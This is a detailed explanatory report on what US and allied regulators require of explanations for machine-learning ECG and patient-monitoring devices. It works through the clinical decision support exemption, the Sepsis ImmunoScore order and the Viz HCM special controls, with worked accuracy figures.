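# What regulators have required of explanations in machine-learning ECG and patient-monitoring devices

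## How these devices work, how they reach the market, and what counts as an explanation

Signal devices are medical devices whose software analyses a physiological recording, such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat or the pressure curve from an artery. Hospitals have used them for decades. The older programs apply rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as reporting a wide spike if the main spike of the heartbeat lasts longer than 120 milliseconds. Newer programs use machine learning. Engineers supply thousands or millions of past recordings with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal settings until its outputs come close to those answers. Machine-learning software now runs in smartwatches, hospital ECG systems and operating-theatre monitors.

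A doctor who doubts a hand-written rule can look it up, but a trained model contains only a very large set of numbers that no engineer chose individually. Regulators have therefore had to decide which facts about testing and which warnings the maker must give users, and whether it must also explain individual results. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes these decisions.

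### From a recording to an alert

A standard electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through ten electrodes on the chest and limbs. The machine combines their voltages into twelve "leads", each a view of the same heartbeat from a different angle. In most leads, a beat appears as a small bump as the upper chambers activate, a sharp spike as the lower chambers activate, and a broader hump as the lower chambers recover. The software receives a ten-second ECG, sampled 500 times a second, as a grid of 60,000 numbers.

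Anaesthetists and intensive-care teams record the arterial pressure waveform through a thin tube in an artery, often at the wrist, when they need to follow blood pressure beat by beat. Each beat appears as a steep rise, a peak and a slower fall. An electroencephalogram (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record voltages from brain cells that fire together, which are much fainter than those in an ECG. Neurologists use it to look for signs of epilepsy, and sleep specialists use it to tell the stages of sleep apart. The FDA's public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, includes EEG software under neurology, such as Holberg EEG's autoSCORE.

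Doctors normally judge whether a heart is weak by its ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left lower chamber that each beat pushes out, and they need an ultrasound scan to measure it. To build software that finds a weak heart from an ECG, engineers collect ECGs from people who also had the scan, and treat the scan as the right answer for each ECG. The model produces a guess, the training procedure shifts the model's settings slightly to reduce the error, and this repeats many times. *Cardiology AI* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, describes models that learned from millions of ECGs paired with ultrasound or MRI scans.

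The trained model takes a new ECG and produces a score, often a number between 0 and 1. A doctor can read a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance of disease only if the maker has checked that about 70 in every 100 people with that score have the condition. To turn the score into an alert, the maker picks a threshold, say 0.3, and the software notifies the doctor whenever the score exceeds it. The same approach works for inputs other than waveforms. eCART, a hospital system whose description Innolitics reproduces, combines vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data into one value, which staff can use to flag ward patients at risk of death or transfer to intensive care.

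Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the device flags. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the device leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, which is what a doctor with an alert on the screen wants to know. It depends on the other two and also on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the people tested:

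positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Invented figures for 10,000 people show how much the threshold and the setting matter.

| | Low threshold, 2% have the condition | Higher threshold, 2% have it | Low threshold, 20% have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity / specificity | 80% / 90% | 60% / 97% | 80% / 90% |
| Flagged, with the condition | 160 | 120 | 1,600 |
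| Flagged, without it | 980 | 294 | 800 |
| Missed | 40 | 80 | 400 |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 29% | 67% |

Raising the threshold spares 686 healthy people a false alarm but misses 40 more sick people. Whether that is a good trade depends on the consequences of a missed case and of a follow-up test. With the same software, an alert that is probably false in a general clinic is probably true in a heart clinic. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between hospitals, so a manufacturer's figures from one population may not hold in another.

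How far a doctor can check the software's output depends on what it estimates. AliveCor's Corvair Monza drafts a first reading of a resting ECG, and the clinician can look at the same trace and disagree. Alerts from Anumana's software for low ejection fraction are harder to check this way, because models of its type respond to patterns that, according to Innolitics, the human eye cannot see in the trace. A cardiologist who doubts an alert has to order a heart scan. Tempus AI's ECG-AF estimates the probability that a patient will develop atrial fibrillation or flutter, two rhythm disorders of the upper chambers, within the next twelve months. No test done at the time of the estimate can confirm or refute it.

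### Three meanings of "explanation"

Imagine a family doctor who receives an alert from the weak-heart software. She might ask for an explanation and mean any of three things.

She might want transparency about the device: what it is for, how the maker built and tested it, and where it fails. This information is the same for every patient. For example, the maker might disclose that it tested the software only in adults, and report the sensitivity and specificity it measured.

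She might want an explanation of the result, meaning an account of what in this patient's recording led the software to its output. One common form is a heat map, which colours the parts of the recording that most influenced the result.

A clinician might also want guidance on what to do next, such as whether to order an ultrasound scan, refer the patient or repeat the ECG. The FDA's definition of reduced ejection fraction notification software includes some of this guidance. As RegDataLab's *QYE — Reduced Ejection Fraction Machine Learning-Based Notification Software* reproduces it, the software suggests the likelihood of a low ejection fraction "for further referral or diagnostic follow-up". Over-the-counter ECG apps on smartwatches include comparable guidance for the public, a statement that the app does not provide a diagnosis.

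A device can supply any one of these without the other two, and none of them can replace another. A heat map does not show how often the software is wrong, since false alerts produce heat maps as readily as true ones. It might, however, show that an alert rests on interference from a loose electrode, which average accuracy figures cannot show. A doctor who knows both the accuracy and the influential part of the trace may still not know whether to send the patient for a scan.

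### The joint principles of June 2024

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly defined transparency, logic and explainability in guiding principles dated 13 June 2024 (MHRA, *Transparency for machine learning-enabled medical devices*, 2024). The FDA's copy, *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, defines transparency as the degree to which a maker clearly communicates appropriate information about a device to the relevant audiences. That information includes intended use, development, performance "and, when available, logic". Logic means information about how the device reached an output, or the basis for a decision or action. Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. The regulators treat logic and explainability as aspects of transparency.

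The regulators do not ask for a model's logic in every case. The qualification "when available" appears in both the definition and the summary table. In the passage on what to communicate, they call it "valuable" to provide the basis of an output, and only when that information is available and easily understood. They do not say who decides whether the logic is available. This is a gap for deep neural networks, because an engineer can nearly always compute a heat map after the fact, and the regulators do not say whether a heat map counts as the logic or only as a related picture.

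The definition also blurs two of the doctor's three questions. Its reference to how the device reached "an output" seems to mean one patient's result, but the summary table uses the phrase "logic of the model", which would be the same for every patient. Guidance on what to do appears separately, as a description of how the maker intends the output to affect clinical decisions.

The regulators are more specific about transparency in the ordinary sense. They call it good practice to disclose known biases and failure modes, confidence intervals, and patient groups that the training or clinical data represent poorly. They suggest telling hospitals how to test the device locally before relying on it, and notifying users when the maker updates it. They also recommend on-screen warnings when users need them, for instance during a high-risk step or when the input has certain characteristics. A warning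 triggered by the input responds to the individual patient's recording but does not explain the device's result.

### How a device reaches the US market

Some decision-support software does not count as a medical device, partly because it lets a professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. For software that does count, the route to market depends on its risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale.

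The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, the baseline duties that apply to all devices. Class II devices carry more risk and must also meet special controls, which are binding conditions for one type of device, such as particular tests or statements in the labelling (all the written information that comes with the device). Class III devices carry the highest risk, and their makers must normally obtain premarket approval with their own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

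Most makers use the 510(k) route, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) quotes the test, which requires the new device to serve the same purpose as the predicate and to use either the same technology or technology whose differences raise no new kinds of safety or effectiveness questions. The maker does not have to prove from scratch that patients benefit.

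A device with no predicate falls into class III automatically, however modest its risk. The De Novo route exists to get it out. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* describes the steps:

1. The maker asks for classification, either after failing to show equivalence in a 510(k) or directly, once it concludes that no predicate exists.
2. It proposes class I or II, submits its evidence, and for class II names the special controls it thinks would make the device type reasonably safe and effective.
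3. The FDA reviews the request, with a goal of 150 review days. It may grant the request if the controls suffice and the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. If it declines, the device stays in class III and the maker may not sell it.
4. On a grant, the FDA creates a new classification regulation for that type of device, publishes the special controls and releases a summary of the evidence.
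5. Later makers can then cite the new device as a predicate and use the 510(k) route.

The fourth step gives the first device of a type its influence, because the FDA attaches the special controls to the type. A competitor that wants the easier route has to meet conditions the agency worked out while reviewing the first device. Viz HCM, ECG software that looks for a disease that thickens the heart muscle, became the first device of one such type in 2023. Tempus AI, Anumana and Bunkerhill Health obtained 510(k) clearances for low-ejection-fraction software under the same regulation in the summer of 2025. Anumana followed in April 2026 with software for cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart, according to RegDataLab's *SHP — Cardiac Amyloidosis Machine Learning-Based Notification Software*.

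Formal publication can lag far behind the classification itself. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), the news log of its device centre, lists the Federal Register notice for the Viz HCM type only on 10 September 2026, after those competitors had received their clearances. The FDA's order for the type covering software that predicts cardiovascular events took effect in February 2022, but the classification applied from March 2018.

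Not every new model goes through this process. Innolitics notes that software that drafts routine ECG readings typically clears under product codes that predate deep learning, even though a neural network has replaced the hand-written rules. Regulators wrote no new special controls for it because its intended use had not changed.

### How many devices there are

Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, analysed the FDA's list of these devices as updated on 4 September 2026. The list held 1,614 authorisations, with decisions up to 29 June 2026. Annual authorisations grew from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Of the total, 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. Twenty-two of the 40 De Novo grants created product codes that were later used for 181 further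 clearances.

These are counts of authorisations, so a product with several cleared versions appears several times. Alshahrani put the number of distinct devices at about 1,195. The list is also incomplete, because the FDA compiles it mainly by searching public summaries and classifications for AI-related terms.

The list does not record the kind of data a device analyses, so the share of signal devices has to be estimated. The closest available proxy is the FDA panel that led the review of each product. The cardiovascular panel led on 154 entries (9.5%) and the neurology panel on 73 (4.5%), together 14.1%. This proxy counts some devices that do not analyse signals and misses some that do. Of the 53 neurology entries since 2023, 21 were surgical navigation and robotic guidance systems, while home tests for sleep apnoea went to the anaesthesiology panel.

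*How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations issued up to December 2024, covering 736 distinct devices, and classified the devices by their input data. According to IntuitionLabs, the paper found that 107 devices (14.5%) use physiological signals and 621 use images. One in seven is a fair working figure, though the two percentages match so closely partly by chance.

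### Which texts bind

Device makers must comply with the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and the regulations the FDA issues under it, including the rule in *Medical Device De Novo Classification Process* (2021), which governs how makers apply for a new classification. Special controls are also binding because the FDA writes them into the regulation for the device type, as it stated in *Medical Devices; Cardiovascular Devices; Classification of the Electrocardiograph Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022), the order covering the ECG apps on smartwatches.

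Guidance documents make recommendations that device makers do not have to follow. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Process* (2021) is guidance, although its title is almost the same as that of the agency's De Novo rule. It is labelled "Contains non-binding guidance", and the FDA invites makers who prefer another approach to discuss that approach with the agency. The June 2024 transparency principles have even less force, since the three regulators offer them as "considerations" for good practice.

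A US manufacturer that does not explain individual results therefore does not violate any of the binding texts named so far, unless a special control for its type of device requires it to explain them. It also does not breach the joint principles if the logic is not "available".

In December 2024 the FDA finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a maker get advance authorisation for listed changes to its software, and it updated that guidance in August 2025. Its broader January 2025 guidance on AI-enabled devices across their whole life was still a draft when Alshahrani described it in November 2026. More guidance may come, as the agency has made AI one of its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

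## The US exemption for software whose basis a clinician can review

US law gives makers an incentive to let clinicians see why software recommends what it does. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device, including some clinical decision support, meaning programs that give professionals suggestions about a patient's care. The maker of a program that meets every condition in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act needs no FDA authorisation and has no special controls to satisfy.

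The exemption gives makers of signal devices no reason to build software that explains itself, because another condition in the same section of the statute excludes those devices.

### The four conditions

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance on the section, sets out the conditions. A program escapes the device definition only if it meets all four:

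1. The signal condition: the maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, such as ECG electrodes and their electronics.
2. The information condition: it displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as clinical studies and practice guidelines.
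3. The recommendation condition: it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. The review condition: it enables the professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The names are shorthand for the conditions that the FDA numbers as criteria 1 to 4. A program that meets all four still counts as a device if it meets the legal test for class III, or if the health secretary finds, after public notice and comment, that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Software that advises patients or carers fails the recommendation condition, so an ECG app for the public could not use the exemption.

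### Why an ECG program cannot explain its way out

The weak-heart software would not qualify for the exemption because it processes a ten-second ECG. The FDA counts the ECG waveform, and even the spike within each beat, as a pattern from a signal acquisition system. Software that processes the waveform therefore fails the signal condition, whether it measures heart rate or looks for structural abnormalities.

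Suppose the maker adds an explanation that shows a cardiologist exactly which features of the trace produced the alert and lets her check each one. The program might then meet the review condition, but it would still be a device, because it fails the signal condition and the exemption requires software to meet every condition. The exemption therefore gives the maker no reason to add the explanation.

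Giving the software numbers instead of the raw trace does little to help it qualify for the exemption. In one FDA example, a program takes five successive intervals between heartbeats, recorded by a portable monitor, and only suggests follow-up testing. The agency treats the five intervals as a pattern and the program as a device. It treats a single blood pressure reading of 120/80 as medical information, but acknowledges a continuum between a single sample and continuous sampling. The guidance does not discuss arterial pressure waveforms by name, but a sensor that streams pressure from an artery closely fits its description of a signal acquisition system.

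The exemption can cover software that starts from a device's diagnosis instead of the trace. Results from a legally marketed device generally count as medical information when clinicians use them in line with its labelling. A program that reads "atrial fibrillation" in a monitor report and ranks the treatment options can meet the recommendation condition, and the maker can point to a published guideline as the basis for the ranking. The clinician can then review the step from diagnosis to treatment, while the step from trace to diagnosis, which is harder to explain, remains in the regulated device.

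A maker may have other reasons to explain an ECG result. Hospitals might prefer a product that does so, or the FDA might require an explanation in the special controls for that type of device. The Viz HCM case tests the second possibility.

### What counts as a reviewable basis

The review condition matters for software that works from ordinary records. To make the device transparent, the FDA recommends that the maker state its intended use, users and patients, list its inputs and explain their relevance. It also recommends a plain-language description of how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of validation studies.

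The agency also recommends that the output show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or corrupted inputs. It adds that clinicians will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the logic applied to the patient, for example how the patient's data matched the criteria in a guideline.

In one of the FDA guidance's hypothetical examples, a maker trains an algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest follow-up after a mammogram. The labelling states the purpose, the users and the outputs, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA still calls the software a device because the maker has not adequately disclosed the inputs, has not shown that the development and validation data were independent, and gives the clinician no information for understanding "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". This is the closest the guidance comes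 to treating a missing explanation of a result as a defect, though the software would be regulated rather than banned.

The FDA is less clear about what a maker of a trained model would have to show to pass. It does not rule such models out, since it accepts "AI/ML techniques" as a description of the general approach. But its three worked examples of software that passes are based on practice guidelines, published clinical studies, and a comparison of a lung patient's daily step count with that of similar patients. In each case the clinician can look at something outside the program. A ranked list of influential variables would fill one of the gaps in the mammogram example, but it would not show the clinician whether the model had weighted them sensibly. The FDA does not say whether such a list would be enough.

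### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA published drafts of its guidance on the exemption in 2017 and 2019 and a final version in September 2022. The 2019 draft drew 67 comments, and some commenters asked how makers could explain machine-learning functions, according to the FDA presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software Final Guidance* (Fulmer and Paulsen, 2022). In the final version, the FDA dropped the 2019 draft's proposals not to enforce its requirements for some decision-support devices.

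The 2022 version was strict about the recommendation condition. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript of the 2022 text despite its title, shows that software had to offer options rather than a single specific output. The FDA counted a risk score for a particular disease as a specific output, so any program that produced one was a device. Software for time-critical decisions also failed the condition. The FDA was concerned about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's suggestion, which it thought more likely when users see only one answer or have to hurry.

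Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions that the statute arguably did not support, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. It did not seek public comment before issuing the revision, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size.

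| | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that analyses an ECG waveform | Device | Device |
| Vital signs taken at separate visits | Not addressed directly | Generally not a pattern by themselves |
| Software that gives a single recommendation | Device | Still fails the recommendation condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
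| Risk scores | Device | The same policy covers some of them |
| Time-critical decisions | Fail the recommendation and review conditions | Fail the review condition; the FDA's examples still cite both |
| Account of the algorithm | Summary of the logic or methods | Summary of the general approach, in detail suited to the user, which may include the logic |

Under the new policy on single recommendations, the FDA promises not to enforce its device requirements, a practice called enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, and Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw the promise. They welcome the lighter disclosure for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, but ask whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a badly validated risk score can harm patients.

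The revision gave more makers a reason to explain their software, but it also reduced the detail the FDA asks for in the explanation. Under the 2022 interpretation, a risk score was a device however well its maker explained it. Now the maker of a non-urgent risk score that uses ordinary records can avoid enforcement if clinicians can review the score's basis. Neither change matters for ECG software.

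### Why a sepsis alarm is a device

Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and it can kill quickly. Hospitals use software that scans patients' records for early signs of it. Such a program may use only a patient's age, vital signs and some laboratory results. If the readings are occasional rather than continuous, the program can plausibly meet the signal condition, so sepsis software is a better test of the review condition than any ECG program.

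The FDA's examples of devices include a program that detects a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a clinician. The alarm gives a specific diagnostic output, so it fails the recommendation condition. The FDA's 2026 promise not to enforce does not apply, because it covers only software that meets all the other conditions, and an alarm also fails the review condition. The FDA argues that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. A better explanation does not answer this objection, because the clinician would still need time to read it. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, confirm that urgency still counts under the review condition, although the FDA removed it from its reading of the recommendation condition.

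By the same reasoning, the FDA does not intend to regulate software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to regulate software that uses the same data to predict an event in the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the agency gives no cut-off between those cases.

The statute does not mention urgency. The FDA infers its rule on urgency from the requirement that the clinician be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation. This inference is convincing for a bedside alarm, but less so for a result that staff order and then wait hours for, as with the first authorised sepsis tool.

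### What the FDA required of Sepsis ImmunoScore

The FDA granted the De Novo request for Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore on 2 April 2024. The software estimates whether an adult has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours. It takes up to 22 values from the hospital record and produces a score from 0 to 100 and one of four risk categories, from low to very high. Clinicians may use it only where they suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. According to the FDA's summary of the evidence, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, the software should behave like a diagnostic test that a clinician orders once, not like a continuous alarm. If required values are missing, it waits up to three and a half hours for them before reporting that there is no result.

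The clinical study ran on stored data from 746 patients at three hospitals, with panels of three physicians deciding who had had sepsis. The score reached 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking of patients with sepsis above those without; the target was 0.75. Among the 698 patients in the main analysis, the proportion with sepsis rose with each category:

| Risk category | Patients | With sepsis |
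|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 (3%) |
| Medium | 157 | 20 (13%) |
| High | 276 | 101 (37%) |
| Very high | 33 | 23 (70%) |

Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 had developed it before the software gave its result, so most of the successes were diagnoses rather than predictions. The FDA's summary describes the three hospitals as independent of the sites that Prenosis used for training and tuning, but its table shows that two of them had supplied patients for tuning. Only the Boston hospital, with about half the patients, was entirely new to the software.

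The special controls in the FDA's order fall into these groups:

- Clinical tests on representative patients, with a justified reference diagnosis, results by subgroup and site, and test data separate from the training data.
- Bench tests of how the output responds to errors in the inputs and to missing values.
- Software verification and a hazard analysis.
- Human factors testing to show that the intended users can operate the device safely and interpret its results correctly.
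- Labelling that summarises the development and validation data, names subpopulations for which the device may perform differently, describes the inputs and outputs, identifies situations in which performance may fall short, and warns against using the output as the sole basis for a decision.
- A plan for monitoring performance after sale, including how the maker will tell users about current performance.

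Another control requires the maker to show each output on screen with the "information necessary to interpret the output", including summaries of the development data and validation results and the description of inputs and outputs. All the items the FDA lists there are the same for every patient. Because the list is introduced by "including", a reviewer could in principle ask for more, but the order does not require the maker to show how much each input contributed to a result.

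Prenosis still shows clinicians the basis for its estimate. The sample screen in the FDA's summary gives a patient a score of 92, in the very high category. Below the score, it lists the values that raised the estimate, including a breathing rate of 63 a minute and a systolic blood pressure of 77, then those that lowered it, and finally albumin, a blood protein for which no result was available. The software sorts the values using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. A white cell count of 11.5, slightly above the usual adult range, appears among the values that lowered the estimate, which would puzzle many doctors. The FDA warns that the relationship between inputs and estimate may be complex. The list describes how each value affected the model's estimate, which need not match how a physician would read the same blood test.

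Prenosis therefore chose to include the list of contributions; the FDA did not require it. The FDA named over-reliance and misreading of results as risks of this type of device, but addressed them through human factors testing, labelling and the rule about interpretive information. The clinical study could not show whether the list helps, because no clinician used it to treat a patient. A later section describes experiments with sepsis advice that bear more directly on that question. A competitor could leave the list out and still meet every special control, although it would also have to show substantial equivalence to Prenosis's device.

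### Sepsis scores without authorisation, and the health-record rule

Long before the 2024 order, many American hospitals were using sepsis scores that the FDA had never reviewed. The best known was a feature of Epic Systems' electronic record software, which runs in much of the country. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on some 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). At the threshold they examined, the score missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and flagged 18% of all stays. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

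Under the FDA's interpretation, a program that raises such an alert is a device whether or not it shows its reasons. But that interpretation leads to clearance only if the FDA enforces it. Epic's score and Sepsis ImmunoScore differ mainly in evidence. Prenosis had to test Sepsis ImmunoScore at several sites, report results by subgroup and plan for monitoring after sale. Hospitals learned how Epic's score performed from outside researchers, after it was in use.

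A different federal rule, known as HTI-1, is meant to close part of that gap. The health department's office for health information technology, which certifies electronic record systems, published it in January 2024. The rule requires developers of certified systems to give users access to 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, its training data, and how the developer tested its validity and fairness. This requirement took effect at the start of 2025. It covers tools whether or not they are devices, but it does not require an explanation of individual results or a minimum level of accuracy. If a hospital adds a predictive tool from another company, the record developer does not have to supply the facts itself.

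In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a deregulatory package called HTI-5. The requirements remain in force until a final rule removes them, so a hospital that relies on the disclosures should check whether one has been issued. Without the requirements, a hospital using an unauthorised score would depend on whatever its supplier chose to disclose.

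## Viz HCM: the conditions set for ECG screening software

The FDA had a clear chance to require explanations from a type of ECG software in January 2023, when Viz.ai filed a De Novo request for software that looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM). HCM is an abnormal thickening of the heart muscle, which in the obstructive form also restricts blood flow out of the heart. It often runs in families, and many people who have it feel well, so they are not sent for the heart scan that would reveal it.

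Viz HCM analyzes 12-lead ECGs that a hospital records during routine care. If the software finds signs of HCM, it notifies a clinician, who can open the ECG and the result on a mobile device. The clinician then reviews the patient's records and decides whether to order imaging. Nothing in the FDA's description of the app suggests that it marks the part of the ECG that triggered the notification.

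The FDA granted the request and explained its reasoning in *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM*. The decision created a regulation, 21 CFR 870.2380, for "cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software". The classification has applied since 3 August 2023, according to Blankenship's *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (2026). Software in this class uses one or more non-invasive measurements to suggest how likely a patient is to have a single heart condition. Makers may offer it as a basis for further testing, but not for diagnosis or for detecting heart rhythm disturbances.

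### What the maker must test

The special controls cover clinical testing, software, human factors and labelling. Clinical testing must use real-world recordings kept out of development. Viz.ai developed its software on 831,329 ECGs from 301,106 patients in the United States, Israel, Germany and Brazil, about 1.5% of whom had HCM. It put all of each patient's ECGs in either the training data or the data for internal checks, so that the software could not score well by matching a patient to an earlier ECG. The separate test set held 3,196 ECGs, 291 of them from patients with HCM.

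The test data must come from "a minimum of 3 geographically diverse sites" that supplied no training data. Viz.ai's study used three hospitals, all in Massachusetts, two in the Boston area and one in Salem, about 25 kilometres up the coast. The FDA noted that the Boston area is racially and ethnically diverse. But hospitals also differ in their ECG machines, in which patients get an ECG and in how readily doctors diagnose HCM, and three hospitals so close together are a limited sample of that variation. The requirement of three sites matches the number of hospitals in Viz.ai's study, so the FDA seems to have made that study's design the minimum standard for competitors.

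The maker must also report results by site, demographic group and ECG equipment, with enough cases in each important group to give an estimate and a confidence interval. The FDA did not apply this requirement strictly. The test set included two American Indian or Alaska Native patients and one Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander patient, none of whom had HCM, so Viz.ai could not estimate sensitivity for either group. For the 31 Black patients with HCM, sensitivity was 64.5% (confidence interval 46.9% to 79.0%), so the true figure could be noticeably lower or higher than the overall sensitivity.

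Another condition concerns the reference diagnosis, meaning the verdict against which the software's output counts as right or wrong. The maker must describe how it reached that verdict. For Viz HCM, a single cardiologist reviewed each patient's chart, along with any imaging, and a second cardiologist re-examined 60 of the cases. This method has two weaknesses:

- A patient without imaging counted as free of HCM if the chart contained no mention of it. The software exists to find people whom doctors have missed, and such a person could have entered the study as a false alarm.
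- The FDA's summary names the Cornell and Sokolow-Lyon criteria as the rules for confirming HCM. Doctors use both to judge from ECG voltages whether heart muscle has thickened. If the cardiologists relied on them, the reference diagnosis partly depended on the same kind of recording that the software was reading.

The patients with HCM had also already been diagnosed. Their ECGs may look more abnormal than those of undiagnosed patients, the people the software is meant to find. If so, the software would find fewer of them than the study suggests.

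Two further, less specific conditions on clinical testing require the maker to show that the output is consistent over the full range of inputs and to justify its accuracy targets by the risks of the follow-up tests. False alerts are more tolerable when they lead to an ultrasound scan than when they lead to a catheter in the heart.

The maker's software documentation must describe the algorithm, its inputs and outputs, and the patients it supports, and report tests in the hospital systems where the software will run. It must also state how differences between ECG machines are expected to affect accuracy, and how the maker checks incoming signal quality and limits the damage from user errors and component failures. The FDA sets no minimum for signal quality. The cardiologists who prepared the Viz HCM test set excluded ECGs with a corrupt lead or a pacemaker, so the published accuracy applies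 to clean recordings.

The controls require a description of the algorithm only in the software documentation, which goes to the FDA rather than to clinicians.

### What the maker must tell users

The labelling must contain seven items:

1. A summary of the test methods, the ECG equipment and patients tested, the results, the demographics of the training and test data with subgroup results, and the minimum performance that users can expect.
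2. The device's limitations, or the groups of patients for whom it may not perform as expected.
3. A warning not to treat the absence of an alert as a reason to rule out follow-up.
4. A statement that the output does not replace a full clinical evaluation and may not suffice as the only basis for further testing.
5. Warnings about recording conditions that could affect the result.
6. "Guidance for interpretation of the measurements and typical follow-up testing".
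7. The type of sensor data the software uses, and the compatible sensors.

None of these, nor the conditions on clinical testing, software and human factors, requires the maker to explain an individual result. The sixth item comes closest, because it requires Viz.ai to tell cardiologists what an alert means and which tests usually follow. But the company writes the labelling before it knows anything about the patient, so the guidance cannot include the reason for a particular patient's alert. In the terms used earlier, the FDA required transparency about the device and some guidance on what to do next.

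The FDA accepted some gaps in the first item too. Viz.ai's labelling gives the full racial mix of the test patients, but for the training patients it lists only the four countries that supplied data, so a doctor cannot tell how many Black patients, for example, the training data included.

The Viz HCM controls do not include the monitoring plan or the on-screen summary that the FDA later required for Sepsis ImmunoScore. Hospital staff may well see the alert in one system and have to look up its accuracy figures in a separate document.

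### What the accuracy figures mean for 10,000 people

In the test, the software flagged 199 of the 291 patients with HCM, a sensitivity of 68.4% (confidence interval 62.8% to 73.5%). It wrongly flagged 25 of the 2,905 patients without HCM, a specificity of 99.1%.

Those counts make the software look better than it would in practice. Of the 224 patients it flagged, 199 had HCM, or 89%. But one patient in eleven in the test set had HCM, because the study design called for many cases. Viz.ai's headline positive predictive value instead assumes that 0.2% of the people screened have HCM, or one in 500. The calculation for 10,000 people runs as follows:

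- 20 people have HCM. The software finds 68.4% of them, about 14, and misses about 6.
- 9,980 people do not have HCM. The software wrongly flags 25 in every 2,905 of them, about 86.
- About 100 people get an alert, and 14 of them have HCM. The positive predictive value is about 14%, and Viz.ai's more exact figure is 13.7%.

An alert raises a person's chance of having HCM from one in 500 to about one in seven. Without an alert, the chance falls to roughly one in 1,600. The labelling has to point out that a doctor who has another reason to suspect HCM should not drop that suspicion because the software gave no alert.

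The software missed more patients in some groups than in others:

| Group | Patients with HCM | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigham and Women's Hospital, Boston | 111 | 82 | 73.9% |
| Massachusetts General Hospital, Boston | 107 | 75 | 70.1% |
| Salem Hospital | 73 | 42 | 57.5% |
| Men | 152 | 114 | 75.0% |
| Women | 139 | 85 | 61.2% |
| Under 40 | 38 | 32 | 84.2% |
| 40 to 65 | 131 | 84 | 64.1% |
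| Over 65 | 122 | 83 | 68.0% |

If the software were equally sensitive in men and women, a gap this large would appear in only about one study in a hundred. The table includes several comparisons, so one is more likely to look striking by chance, but a hospital should still plan for the software to miss about four in ten women with HCM. The weaker result at Salem is also a reason to doubt that figures from two large Boston teaching hospitals would hold at a smaller hospital elsewhere. The FDA published these differences and authorised the device without setting a minimum sensitivity for any group.

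The FDA argued that false alarms were acceptable because HCM is hard to diagnose, the follow-up tests carry little risk, and the software could find people who have no symptoms. It regarded missed cases as the main risk and wrote that specificity was high enough to address it. That reasoning is faulty as written, because specificity measures false alarms, not missed cases. A better defence is that the software works alongside ordinary care. The six people it misses would also have gone undetected without it, so they are no worse off, provided that nobody takes the lack of an alert to mean that they don't have HCM.

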